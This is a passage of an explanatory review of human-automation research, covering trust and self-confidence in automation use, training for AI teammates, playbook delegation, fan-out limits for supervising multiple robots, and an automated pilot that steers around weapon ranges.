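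Here too, differences in use did not match differences in measured knowledge. The guide group did better than the manual group on multiple-choice questions immediately after training, but the advantage was no longer significant when Zhang and colleagues tested everyone again after the drive. With 12 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their measure of use is also ambiguous, because a driver who switches a function on many times must also have stopped using it many times. The guide group may have relied on the automation more or been quicker to take over from it.

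Explaining how an AI works can even leave its use unchanged and make the results worse. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an AI assistant. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

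The people who saw the longer video did better on questions about the assistant's inner workings. They did not ask for significantly more suggestions or accept a significantly larger share of them. But they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues think that feeling they understood the system may have made these people trust it too much. The evidence for that is thin, because the analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory and a pilot with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, 11% of accepted suggestions contained errors in the group that learned how the assistant worked, compared with 22% in the other group. The finding that people's use of the assistant did not clearly change is easier to accept. In interviews, they said they took a suggestion when it sounded like them or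 when they were stuck, and neither depends on knowing how a language model works.

### Risk, scores and effort

In the surveillance game, the introductions had a clearer effect on how players shared out danger than on which mode they chose. The document and practice groups ordered the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did (p = 0.021), and ordered it to look only for targets less often (p = 0.0007). Only the second difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The control group began to do the same in later rounds, so the introductions helped players discover sooner what they were already learning for themselves.

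The document group was the most likely to follow the cautious plan and leave all the weapons to the agent. This may be why its scores varied much less than the other groups', with a standard deviation of 140 points, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). The average scores were nearly the same, at 1,275 points for the control group, 1,287 for the document group and 1,295 for the practice group.

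Bowers and colleagues count the document group's caution as a drawback because it kept many players from the highest scores. That judgment depends on the game's generous bonus for finishing early. A commander responsible for real aircraft might well prefer a method that gives the same average with fewer disasters. The document group also improved more steadily than the others and scored highest of the three in the final round, so its caution can't have hurt its scores much.

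The practice group took more risks and reported significantly more effort and frustration, although its overall workload was not significantly higher. It also used Auto most, and Auto needs no orders, so the extra effort may have come from players flying their own aircraft into danger, which no agent setting would have prevented. Consistent with this, players tended to be more frustrated when they had identified more weapons than the agent had.

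### The recommended mix

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice with the agent and a period of free exploration. They also suggest correcting the misconceptions of experts as well as novices, and adjusting the technical detail to the reader, since participants with AI experience wanted more. The combination is sensible, because the document helped people find a good division of labour quickly and practice made them willing to try Auto. But none of the three groups received the combination, and the practice round was closer to free exploration than to structured training, so support for structured training has to come from other evidence.

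Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, studied a virtual reality game in which players build railway lines and can ask an AI agent, by voice, to do part of the work. Four volunteers practised as they liked. Four others had guided practice, in which they first asked the agent to do particular tasks on a schedule, and then had to use it for one action every 30 seconds. In the test sessions that followed, all four guided players kept using the agent, on average about once for every 12 actions of their own. Only one of the four who had practised freely used it. Five more volunteers then had the guided practice, and all five used the agent.

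The guided players did not perform better, however. Wu and colleagues suggest that repetition had made asking the agent almost effortless, and that people who practised freely may have learned more about designing a railway network. These pilot studies are tiny, but they show another way that use can be a misleading sign of understanding. The experimenters got people to use the agent by drilling them, but did not measure whether they understood it any better.

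In a later study by several of the same researchers, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), guided practice again led to much stronger teamwork with the agent, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher. The timing of players' calls on the agent mattered a great deal, and the agent helped most when the stakes were highest. A structured practice round for the surveillance game could therefore have players switch the agent to Auto while their own aircraft is near a weapon and take back the settings once they are clear.

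## Plant operators choosing between manual and automatic control

Some players of the surveillance game said they hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it. Research on industrial plants suggests that people may also leave automation off because they trust themselves more than the machine. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the early 1990s at the University of Illinois, using a simulated juice pasteurization plant. They published their main results in 1992 and 1994. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments from this work.

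The operator controls a pump that feeds in the juice, a pump that supplies steam, and a heater. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the simulation, where the operator aims to produce as much as possible without burning any juice or sending it through again. Changes take time to move through the plant, which makes it hard to run by hand. Manual control resembles waypoint control because the operator picks every setting. Under automatic control, a controller picks the setting while the operator supervises.

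### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers as the trials went on. In later experiments, they also asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control. They introduced both brief and persistent faults, and compared the ratings with each operator's use of the controllers.

After a fault appeared, trust declined gradually over several trials and then recovered gradually, a pattern researchers call inertia. Trust in the automation of one pump never recovered fully, although the automation had become more reliable again.

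Trust and self-confidence together were a good guide to what operators did. A statistical model based on the two ratings and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. It also worked in another experiment with different faults, where the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. In simplified form, the model for one controller is

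U(n) = a·U(n − 1) + b·[T(n) − S(n)] + c + e(n)

where U(n) is the share of trial n that the operator spends in automatic control, T(n) is trust in the controller and S(n) is self-confidence. The constant a measures inertia, or how far operators carry on as before. The constant b measures the effect of the gap between trust and self-confidence, c is the operator's standing bias for or against automation, and e(n) is whatever remains unexplained. Inertia probably accounts for part of the model's success, since anyone who rarely changes modes is easy to predict from the previous trial.

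The equation has no term for how well the operator understands the controller, so in this model understanding can affect the choice of mode only by changing trust, self-confidence or bias.

### A worked example

Gao and Lee turned these findings into a simulation of how operators decide. In their version, an operator's preference for automatic control is the gap between trust and self-confidence, and trust moves part of the way towards the automation's apparent capability on each trial:

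P(n) = T(n) − S(n)

T(n) = (1 − k)·T(n − 1) + k·B(n)

Here B(n) is how capable the automation seems on trial n, and k sets how fast trust adjusts to it. Setting k to 0.5 fitted Lee and Moray's 1992 data well. Operators leave automatic control only when P falls below −θ, and return to it only when P rises above +θ. Gao and Lee set the threshold θ at 0.27.

This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out the random variation in Gao and Lee's model. Two operators start in automatic control, each with trust of 0.8 in the automation. Their self-confidence stays constant, at 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other. The automation's perceived capability is normally 0.8, but a fault lowers it to 0.2 for five trials.

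| Trial | Trust of both operators | Preference and mode, less confident operator | Preference and mode, more confident operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.80 | +0.30, automatic | +0.10, automatic |
| Second with the fault | 0.35 | −0.15, automatic | −0.35, manual |
| Fifth with the fault | 0.22 | −0.28, manual | −0.48, manual |
| Second after the repair | 0.65 | +0.15, manual | −0.05, manual |
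| Fifth after the repair | 0.78 | +0.28, automatic | +0.08, manual |

The more confident operator never goes back to automatic control. Her trust in it can rise no higher than 0.8, so her preference for it can't exceed +0.10, well short of the threshold for switching back. She had the same preference before the fault, but she used automatic control then because she had no reason to leave it. Someone reading the record of her last trials would see her avoiding a mode that she may understand perfectly and trusts slightly more than herself.

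Conversely, an operator with self-confidence of only 0.1 and trust of 0.4 would switch the automation on, and might have little idea of how it works.

The example assumes that operators in manual control can see when the automation is working properly again, but often they can't. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller, who can watch how well a radar performs even while ignoring its information, with someone using a photocopier, who can judge the automatic sorter only by using it. In their simulations, people returned to repaired automation sooner when they could observe it from manual control. This may explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump never fully recovered, whereas people in some other experiments went back to automation without delay. Someone who avoids Auto in the surveillance game is in much the same position as the photocopier user, since they can find out how well Auto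 chooses its settings only by using it.

Using manual control can also build the self-confidence that leads people to keep using it. Gao and Lee tested their model on an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran the plant for 38 four-minute trials while faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. In the data Gao and Lee examined from six participants, self-confidence rose markedly when people took over during faults in the automation, which is reasonable because they were getting practice. A temporary fault can therefore make people more likely to use manual control even after the automation is working again.

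The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in See's four experimental conditions. But Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures probably overstate how well it would predict a new group of operators.

### Later tests of the idea

A larger experiment supports the idea that the gap between trust and self-confidence matters. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, had about 150 students match package barcodes while dispatching trucks within three seconds of their filling up. An optional alert told the students when to dispatch, but it made a mistake on two trucks out of 15. After working with and without the alert, they chose whether to use it, once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one.

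Self-confidence exceeded trust most among students who never chose the alert and least among those who chose it both times. But the students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choices.

Self-confidence was a poor guide to skill. The students dispatched 63% of trucks correctly in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, but their self-confidence was about the same in both. In another of Patton's experiments, 50 people tried to identify the one hostile ship among several moving ones. An AI aid raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%, yet people who did badly without it were no more likely to switch it on. The gap between trust and self-confidence was also only weakly related to use (a correlation of 0.27, p = 0.06). If people don't know how badly they are doing, they may reject an aid for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it.

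Trust alone predicts use poorly when researchers compare one person with another. In Patton's review of earlier studies, the average correlation between trust and use was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. For the 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, the correlations were slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.23, but the sample was too small to distinguish them from zero. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation across people.

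This is consistent with Lee and Moray's model, which followed the same operators over many trials and allowed for their individual biases. An operator's use of automation may rise and fall with her trust, even if people who are more trusting in general use it no more than others do. Someone studying a log of command modes is therefore likely to learn more from a change in one person's habits than from a difference between two people.

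*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that trust did not predict how long 17 US Army aviators used automation. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, managing four simulated cockpit tasks at once, and could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when prompted. The result held for both their general willingness to trust technology and their trust in this system. They also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

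The task and the workload mattered more. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications or system monitoring, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking it. Lee's operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, so leaving a controller on does not necessarily free the operator's attention.

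Ranes and colleagues measured trust but not self-confidence, so they did not test whether the difference between the two predicted use. Their sample of seventeen people was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust.

The idea that people can trust a machine before they can predict it is less certain than it once seemed. Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments on a simulated plant suggested that trust rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and only later on its predictability. But Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier attempt to replicate this failed. Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence doesn't depend on that sequence.

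### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

If people reject automation after seeing it fail, explaining the failures might help. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tried this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether photographs of terrain each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid that gave its own verdict.

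The students at first expected the aid to be reliable. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The explanation could thus correct disuse of a good aid but encourage misuse of a bad one. Lee and See define *calibration* as how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, and *resolution* as how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad aids alike improves calibration for the good ones and worsens it for the bad ones, without improving resolution.

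A person can also know why an aid errs without knowing when it is wrong. Suppose an aid looks for human shapes and sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier. Someone who knows this may forgive a false alarm that would otherwise seem stupid. But when the aid reports a soldier they can't see, they still don't know whether it has mistaken a shadow for one. If the person is right 75% of the time and the aid 60%, deferring to the aid whenever they disagree will make the results worse, even if its mistakes now seem sensible.

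An explanation would improve users' judgment more if it included conditions they can recognise, such as strong shadows at dusk, and how often the aid fails in them. To test whether it had worked, researchers would need to check that people relied on the aid more when it was right and less when it was wrong, because overall use could rise whether judgment improved, worsened or stayed the same. Displays that explain a machine's plan would need the same test.

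### Familiar controls that are good enough

The plant model treats inertia as a number to estimate, but a study of a robot for visiting older people at home gives a better idea of what inertia can look like. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people played a caregiver driving a wheeled robot with a camera and screen around an apartment. In the simpler task, they found and greeted the resident, played by another robot. In the more complex one, they checked the apartment for hazards, such as a running tap or anything on the floor that could cause a fall.

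The robot had two modes. In assisted teleoperation, the person steered and the robot slowed down near obstacles. The person steered mainly with a pointer on the video image, which allowed precise changes of speed and direction, but could also use arrow buttons for simple moves such as backing up. In autonomous navigation, the person clicked on a map or a room's name and the robot found its own way. Everyone practised with both modes before starting.

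About four people kept to the arrows when steering. Olatunji and colleagues think this was because the arrows were familiar and gave a "good enough" result. Several participants never fully explored the other controls, including the map, and had little reason to as long as the robot was getting where they wanted it to go. According to slides from a 2021 National Academies presentation, people will also ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task by hand.

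Habit and enjoyment don't imply a lack of understanding, since someone may know exactly what the map does and not bother with it. It is also unclear whether the habit amounted to disuse. In the complex task, 11 of the 20 participants completed everything when autonomous navigation was available, compared with 10 when they had only assisted teleoperation.

Participants with autonomous navigation could switch to steering the robot themselves, and twelve did, three in the simpler task and nine in the more complex one. Sometimes they switched because they didn't understand what the robot was doing, but often switching was a sensible way to handle a practical problem. They took over when the robot got stuck, when they wanted to adjust its position, when they had given it the wrong destination, or when they feared it would hit something. That fear was justified, because the robot's laser scanned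 at only one height and it occasionally bumped into objects that protruded above or below that level. Six of the twelve returned to autonomous navigation once they had dealt with the problem, while the other six kept switching back and forth until they finished.

Others relied too much on the automated functions and did not recognise their limits. But Olatunji and colleagues had guided participants to use autonomous navigation in those trials, so the choice was not entirely the participants' own.

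Requiring people to use an unfamiliar mode for a while may help to distinguish habit from a considered choice. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) made people use an AI aid heavily while they learned to interpret ship movements, then let them decide when to use it. Participants then used the aid less than during training, but performed better than they had without it. Similarly, a caregiver who has to use the map for a few trips and then goes back to the arrows has at least compared the two.

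## Waypoints, ready-made plays or both: one operator with many robots

An operator with a single robot can command it slowly, as the caregivers did with arrow buttons. With eight robots, the other seven get no attention while the operator commands one. Researchers who wanted one person to run a whole team therefore looked for orders that were quick to give and kept the robots busy for longer. They borrowed the idea of a *play* from team sports, where a captain calls a named plan that the team already knows and the players work out their own movements within it.

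### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, turned this idea into a design for command interfaces called a Playbook. They argue that human and machine need a shared model of the work, arranged in levels from whole missions down to single movements, so that the human can delegate at any level. The operator decides with each order how much to leave to the machine, so the machine's autonomy is not fixed.

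*Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial". In the software, this play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences. The operator must then add four locations (the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point). Pressing "Finish Plan" leaves the rest to the planning software, including the choice of aircraft if the operator has not made it. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

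An operator who wants more control can specify any part of the plan in more detail. For the flight in, she can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, limit the altitude on take-off, or set waypoints. The software fills in what she has left open and reports back if no plan fits, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A waypoint in a Playbook can fix one point in a plan that the machine otherwise makes itself, whereas a waypoint order in the surveillance game turned off the agent's path planning altogether.

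Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction: a goal, a plan, something to avoid, something to include, and a policy on which results matter more than others. A machine given a goal should reach it by any available means, while one given a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. Suppose an operator wants photographs of a bridge, and fog covers the river. A drone told to photograph the bridge will look for a clear angle, but a drone told to fly up the river taking pictures will do so even if the pictures show only fog. An operator who thinks she has set a goal when the software treats her order as a plan misjudges what the machine will do, much like someone with mode confusion.

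Explicit orders may also help operators judge how far to trust a machine. Miller, in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that an instruction defines the results and methods to expect, so the supervisor can compare the machine's behaviour with them. An operator who leaves a drone in Auto has given no such instruction, so if the drone turns around, she may not know whether that is a mistake.

### Capture the flag with four robots and with eight

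*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple Playbook. They used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the interface, the operator could direct robots by waypoint, call plays, or do both. A robot told to patrol the border, for instance, kept moving along it and reacted to attacks without further instructions.

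In the first experiment, the operator could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, operators performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

This freedom is valuable against an unpredictable opponent because a play depends on assumptions about what the other side will do. Suppose the operator sends all her robots on the offensive, and the opponent attacks instead of guarding its flag. With only plays, she must switch to another ready-made plan, but if she also has waypoints, she can send the nearest robot to block the attacker and let the rest carry on.

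The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in the orders available and in how many robots one order could cover. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes them in more detail. A "super-play" was a plan for a group of robots, such as a mixture of attack and defence.

| Robots covered by one order | Interfaces tested |
|---|---|
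| One | Waypoints only; plays only |
| All | Waypoints only; super-plays only |
| Any number the operator selects | Waypoints only; plays only; super-plays only; free choice of all three |

With four robots, operators did better with the flexible interfaces (bottom row). Their performance with the less flexible ones dropped when the automation was poorly suited to the situation or something unexpected happened. The advantage of flexible interfaces disappeared with eight robots. Operators also reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and with the three waypoint-only interfaces than with those that offered plays.

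"Flexible" mostly meant that operators could choose how many robots to command at once. Only one of the four flexible interfaces also let them choose between waypoints and plays, so the second experiment is better evidence for the value of that choice.

Furukawa, who worked on the experiments, suspected that the benefit disappeared because choosing takes effort. An operator with the most flexible interface had to pick a kind of order and then the robots to receive it. Four robots can form 15 different groups, including groups of one, and eight can form 255. A busy operator doesn't consider every group but still has to choose one.

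He tested the explanation with a computer model of the operator, running it 1,000 times for each interface and team size. He assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they need to intervene twice as often with eight robots as with four. Simulated workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and the overall pattern resembled what people had reported.

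This support is limited because the model assumed that choosing takes time. The simulation shows that this added time could produce the pattern, but other causes are possible. For two of the interfaces, the model at first gave workloads far below the real ones, and Furukawa improved the match by changing how often the simulated operator had to intervene. A direct test would measure how long real operators take to choose.

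### How many robots one person can run

Researchers estimate how many robots one operator can handle with a quantity called *fan-out*. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. While one robot is working unattended, the operator can attend to others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the robot itself gives

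fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect tolerance* as a robot's ability to manage without attention. A neglected robot's performance can fall suddenly, when something breaks, or slowly, as when a faulty direction sensor makes it drift further off course. Operators find slow decline harder to notice, so a robot's neglect time may seem longer than it is.

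Suppose a waypoint takes 8 seconds to choose and place, and keeps a robot busy for 24 seconds. The fan-out is 24/8 + 1 = 4. A task order such as "search this field" might take 12 seconds to give but keep the robot busy for 108, so its fan-out is 108/12 + 1 = 10. The task order takes 50% longer to give, but the operator can run 2.5 times as many robots because each order lasts so much longer.

Both figures are too optimistic because they assume the operator never rests and each robot needs help exactly when the operator becomes free. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites earlier research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time interacting with the system. In this example, that limit alone would reduce four robots to two and ten to seven.

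Mitchell and colleagues add the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. It also waits while the operator works out what to do with it, but the interaction time already includes this. Their corrected formula therefore comes down to

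fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1.

The waiting times in this table are again only illustrative.

| | Waypoint orders | Task orders |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 24 s | 108 s |
| Interaction time | 8 s | 12 s |
| Fan-out without waiting | 4 | 10 |
| Average time in the queue | 4 s | 6 s |
| Average time unnoticed | 4 s | 18 s |
| Fan-out with waiting | 24/16 + 1 = 2.5 | 108/36 + 1 = 4 |

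The example gives task orders a longer unnoticed wait because an operator who hasn't looked at a robot for nearly two minutes is less likely to see it stop. Task orders still allow more robots, but they lose most of their advantage. An alarm that cut the unnoticed wait from 18 seconds to 6 would raise the fan-out for task orders from 4 to 5.5. Halving the time it takes to give an order would raise it only to 4.6.

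The corrected formula is rough. While one robot is in the queue, the operator is usually busy with another, so the formula can count the same seconds twice. Queues also grow as robots are added, so waiting times measured with four robots don't reliably predict what would happen with ten. The formula is more useful for comparing interfaces than for deciding how many operators to hire.

### When the operator fails to notice

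Mitchell and colleagues measured these waits in an experiment where each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets on schedule. The aircraft flew themselves, while the participants changed plans and, with most versions of the software, gave the orders to arm and fire. The versions differed in how much they helped the participant. Lack of situation awareness accounted for most of the total waiting time. The researchers conclude that there must be a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise, because that person always has to keep track of events.

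The most automated version, in which the software went ahead unless the operator vetoed the action, did best on several measures. But it also led aircraft to destroy more friendly targets. Fan-out doesn't reflect these mistakes, since an aircraft that attacks the wrong target without delay has spent no time waiting.

A less automated version performed worst, although its designers had meant it to prevent overload. It showed a timeline of upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Participants became overwhelmed as they tried to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft, which took attention away from the next few minutes, the only part they needed to fix. The simulation's rules may have encouraged this, because participants could ask to postpone a target's deadline and knew that early requests had a better chance. By the researchers' formula, the simulation approved 86% of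 requests made 15 minutes ahead, but only 12% of those made one minute ahead.

People don't always use a mode as its designers intended. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which the software announced an action and would carry it out unless the operator objected. Participants consistently carried out the action by hand before the software could. A log would record a highly automated mode, even though they were approving and executing every step themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants may not have trusted the recommendations or may not have evaluated them properly.

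### One waypoint for the whole team

One order can cover several robots, although fan-out treats each robot as a separate job. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, by Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, contrasts attending to robots one by one with managing sub-teams in the style of a playbook. If four robots can follow a single order and keep out of each other's way, the operator in effect supervises one thing.

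*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point. Twenty-two cadets, soldiers and civilians moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three *phase lines*, which are lines on a military map that coordinate when and where units advance. Each participant did the task twice. In one condition they placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept formation by themselves.

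| Average | Waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Formation score out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

The differences in time, workload and usability were not significant. The difference in formation was significant, but the team order guaranteed a perfect formation score. Only six of the 22 participants kept the wedge throughout without a collision or near-collision when they placed every waypoint themselves, which shows how hard the job was without the team order.

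Participants were also significantly more aware of the situation when they commanded the team as a whole (p = 0.02). The gain was small, at five percentage points, which is less than half a question per mission because the researchers asked one question every 30 seconds. The team order alone may not explain the gain, because the conditions used different software and participants in the team condition placed all their waypoints before the robots set off. They may have been more aware because their planning was finished.

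The similar workload ratings are not strong evidence that team orders fail to save effort. The robots went in a straight line over flat ground, nothing unexpected happened, and participants rated both conditions very easy. Aldridge and colleagues had also calculated that they needed 36 people to detect the differences they expected. A harder mission might have shown a clearer difference between the two methods, and one that required the robots to break formation might have favoured individual waypoints.

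### Driving the robot helper or telling it what to do

Yadav and colleagues found a much larger advantage for higher-level orders in a virtual herding experiment. In 90-second trials, the 24 participants penned an average of 20 of the 25 animals when they gave the robot sheepdog commands, but only 10 when they steered it with a joystick. On a 21-point scale, their average workload was 9.7 with the commands and 11.9 with the joystick.

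In the West Point experiment, the group order mainly saved clicks, and participants already knew where the robots should go. In the herding task, the hard part was knowing where the sheepdog should stand to push a moving flock towards the pen, and the commands included a method for working this out. A higher-level order probably helps most when it contains knowledge that the operator lacks or has no time to apply.

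Yadav and colleagues also suggest that the commands made performance more robust when the flock was unstable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants penned fewer animals when the flock tended to scatter, and the advantage of the commands did not differ significantly between loose and tight flocks (p = 0.133).

Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick. They had practised with both methods and used both in scored trials, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their preference. One said, "I like to have control over the agent at all times." Yadav and colleagues do not report whether these ten were unusually good at using it, but the average difference between the methods was so large that some of them had probably done worse with the joystick. Their choice may have reflected how they liked to work more than what they understood or which method gave the best result.

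When the researchers asked about an ideal control scheme, 14 participants proposed combining the two. One liked the commands but thought the robot's arcs around the flock were sometimes too tight, and wanted a button to adjust them. Miller's interface offers this kind of control by letting the operator keep the play and change one detail. Adjusting the arcs this way would be less disruptive than taking over the joystick, because the robot would still do the rest of the work. Direct steering could remain for situations the commands handle badly, such as a flock that splits into several groups.

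### The cost of one more decision

Combining modes lets the operator give a quick order when it fits and a precise one otherwise, but the operator has to choose a mode each time. The fan-out formula can show when the flexibility is worth the extra decisions.

This example uses the earlier numbers but leaves out waiting. A play takes 12 seconds to call and gives 108 seconds of useful work if it suits the situation, but none if it doesn't. A waypoint takes 8 seconds to set and always gives 24 seconds of useful work. An operator with both calls a play when it suits the situation and otherwise sets a waypoint.

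| Fan-out | Plays suit 80% of situations | Plays suit 50% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Plays only | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Both, with no time needed to choose | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Both, with 2 seconds to choose each time | 7.9 | 6.5 |

When plays usually suit the situation, having both modes is worthwhile only if the operator can choose between them in less than about 1.5 seconds. When plays fail half the time, having both is worthwhile even if choosing takes up to 4.7 seconds. This fits the finding that RoboFlag operators benefited from having both modes against an unpredictable opponent. It also suggests how a flexible interface could lose its advantage with eight robots, if operators needed longer to choose.

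The calculation assumes that the operator recognises when a play is unsuitable. To do that, she has to know what the robots will do under the play and which assumptions about the opponent it is based on. Without this knowledge, she spends the extra seconds and may still choose the wrong mode, so she might be better off with only one mode. An operator with many robots may also keep calling plays because she has no time to consider anything else.

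## Directing aircraft that fly themselves: a crew simulator and drone wingmen

Unlike the RoboFlag robots, which carried out whatever order the operator gave them, an automated pilot might change or refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft. Researchers at Georgia Tech, some of whom later built the two-aircraft surveillance game, studied how people react to such changes and refusals in a 2024 flight-simulator experiment. They wanted to know whether someone who can't fly could carry out a mission aboard an aircraft that flies itself.

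Participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and played an intelligence analyst searching for armed enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo ships off the coast of San Diego. To classify a ship, they had to get the aircraft close enough for its cameras, but armed ships damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range. The aim was to classify every ship quickly and with as little damage as possible.

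In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues analysed results from 27 people. Of these, 21 had no experience with AI and 22 had no flying experience. Each person flew eight missions, covering four behaviours of the automated pilot at two levels of difficulty. The easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, while the harder ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern.

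The researchers decided which behaviour each person had on each mission. This avoids a problem with the surveillance game, where players who were good with waypoints could choose to use them. But because nobody chose a mode, the evidence about preferences comes from ratings and interviews.

### Four ways for an AI to share the controls

In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues separate authority over the route from responsibility for avoiding weapons.

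| Behaviour | What the automated pilot does | Authority over the route | Responsibility for avoiding weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flies a set search pattern, but leaves it for any waypoint the human sets | Human | Human |
| Collaborative | Flies the pattern, and accepts or refuses the human's waypoints | Shared | Human |
| Collision Avoidance | Flies the pattern or to the human's waypoints, steering around weapon ranges | Human | Shared |
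| Search Optimization | Suggests a better search pattern on request, which the human can accept or reject | Human | Human |

The Waypoint behaviour is more automatic than waypoint control in the surveillance game, because the aircraft keeps searching when nobody gives it an order. In Collaborative, the automated pilot shows an alert when it rejects a waypoint, but gives no reason and continues its pattern.

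Collision Avoidance relies on a *control barrier function*, a formula that limits how fast the aircraft may approach danger. If d is the distance to an armed ship and R is the range of its weapons, then

h = d² − R²

is positive outside the weapons' range and zero at its edge. The software doesn't let h shrink faster than αh, where α is a constant that sets how boldly the aircraft may fly. For a stationary ship, this gives

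closing speed ≤ α(d² − R²) / 2d.

The software calculates the steering command that would take the aircraft straight to its next waypoint. If that command would break the limit, the software substitutes the closest one that wouldn't, so it changes the human's order as little as possible.

Suppose R is 5 km, α is 0.05 per second, and the aircraft is flying straight at the ship at 120 metres per second. At 10 km the limit is 188 metres per second, so nothing changes. At about 7.9 km the limit falls to 120, and the aircraft has to start turning or slowing down. At 5 km the limit is zero, and the aircraft can only go around the ship or away from it.

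### Less damage, longer missions

A second paper, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews for Intelligence, Surveillance* by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares Waypoint and Collision Avoidance in more detail. It lists 28 participants, but its percentages fit 27, so it probably describes the same experiment.

On the easier missions, the aircraft took hardly any damage with either behaviour. On the harder ones, damage rose with Waypoint but usually stayed low with Collision Avoidance. However, missions took longer with Collision Avoidance, by up to 20% according to a later paper from the group.

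The researchers combined damage and time, weighted equally, into a score from 0 to 1. On the harder missions, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.163 with Waypoint and 0.057 with Collision Avoidance. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that Collision Avoidance makes results more predictable and ensures a minimum standard even from the least skilled operator.

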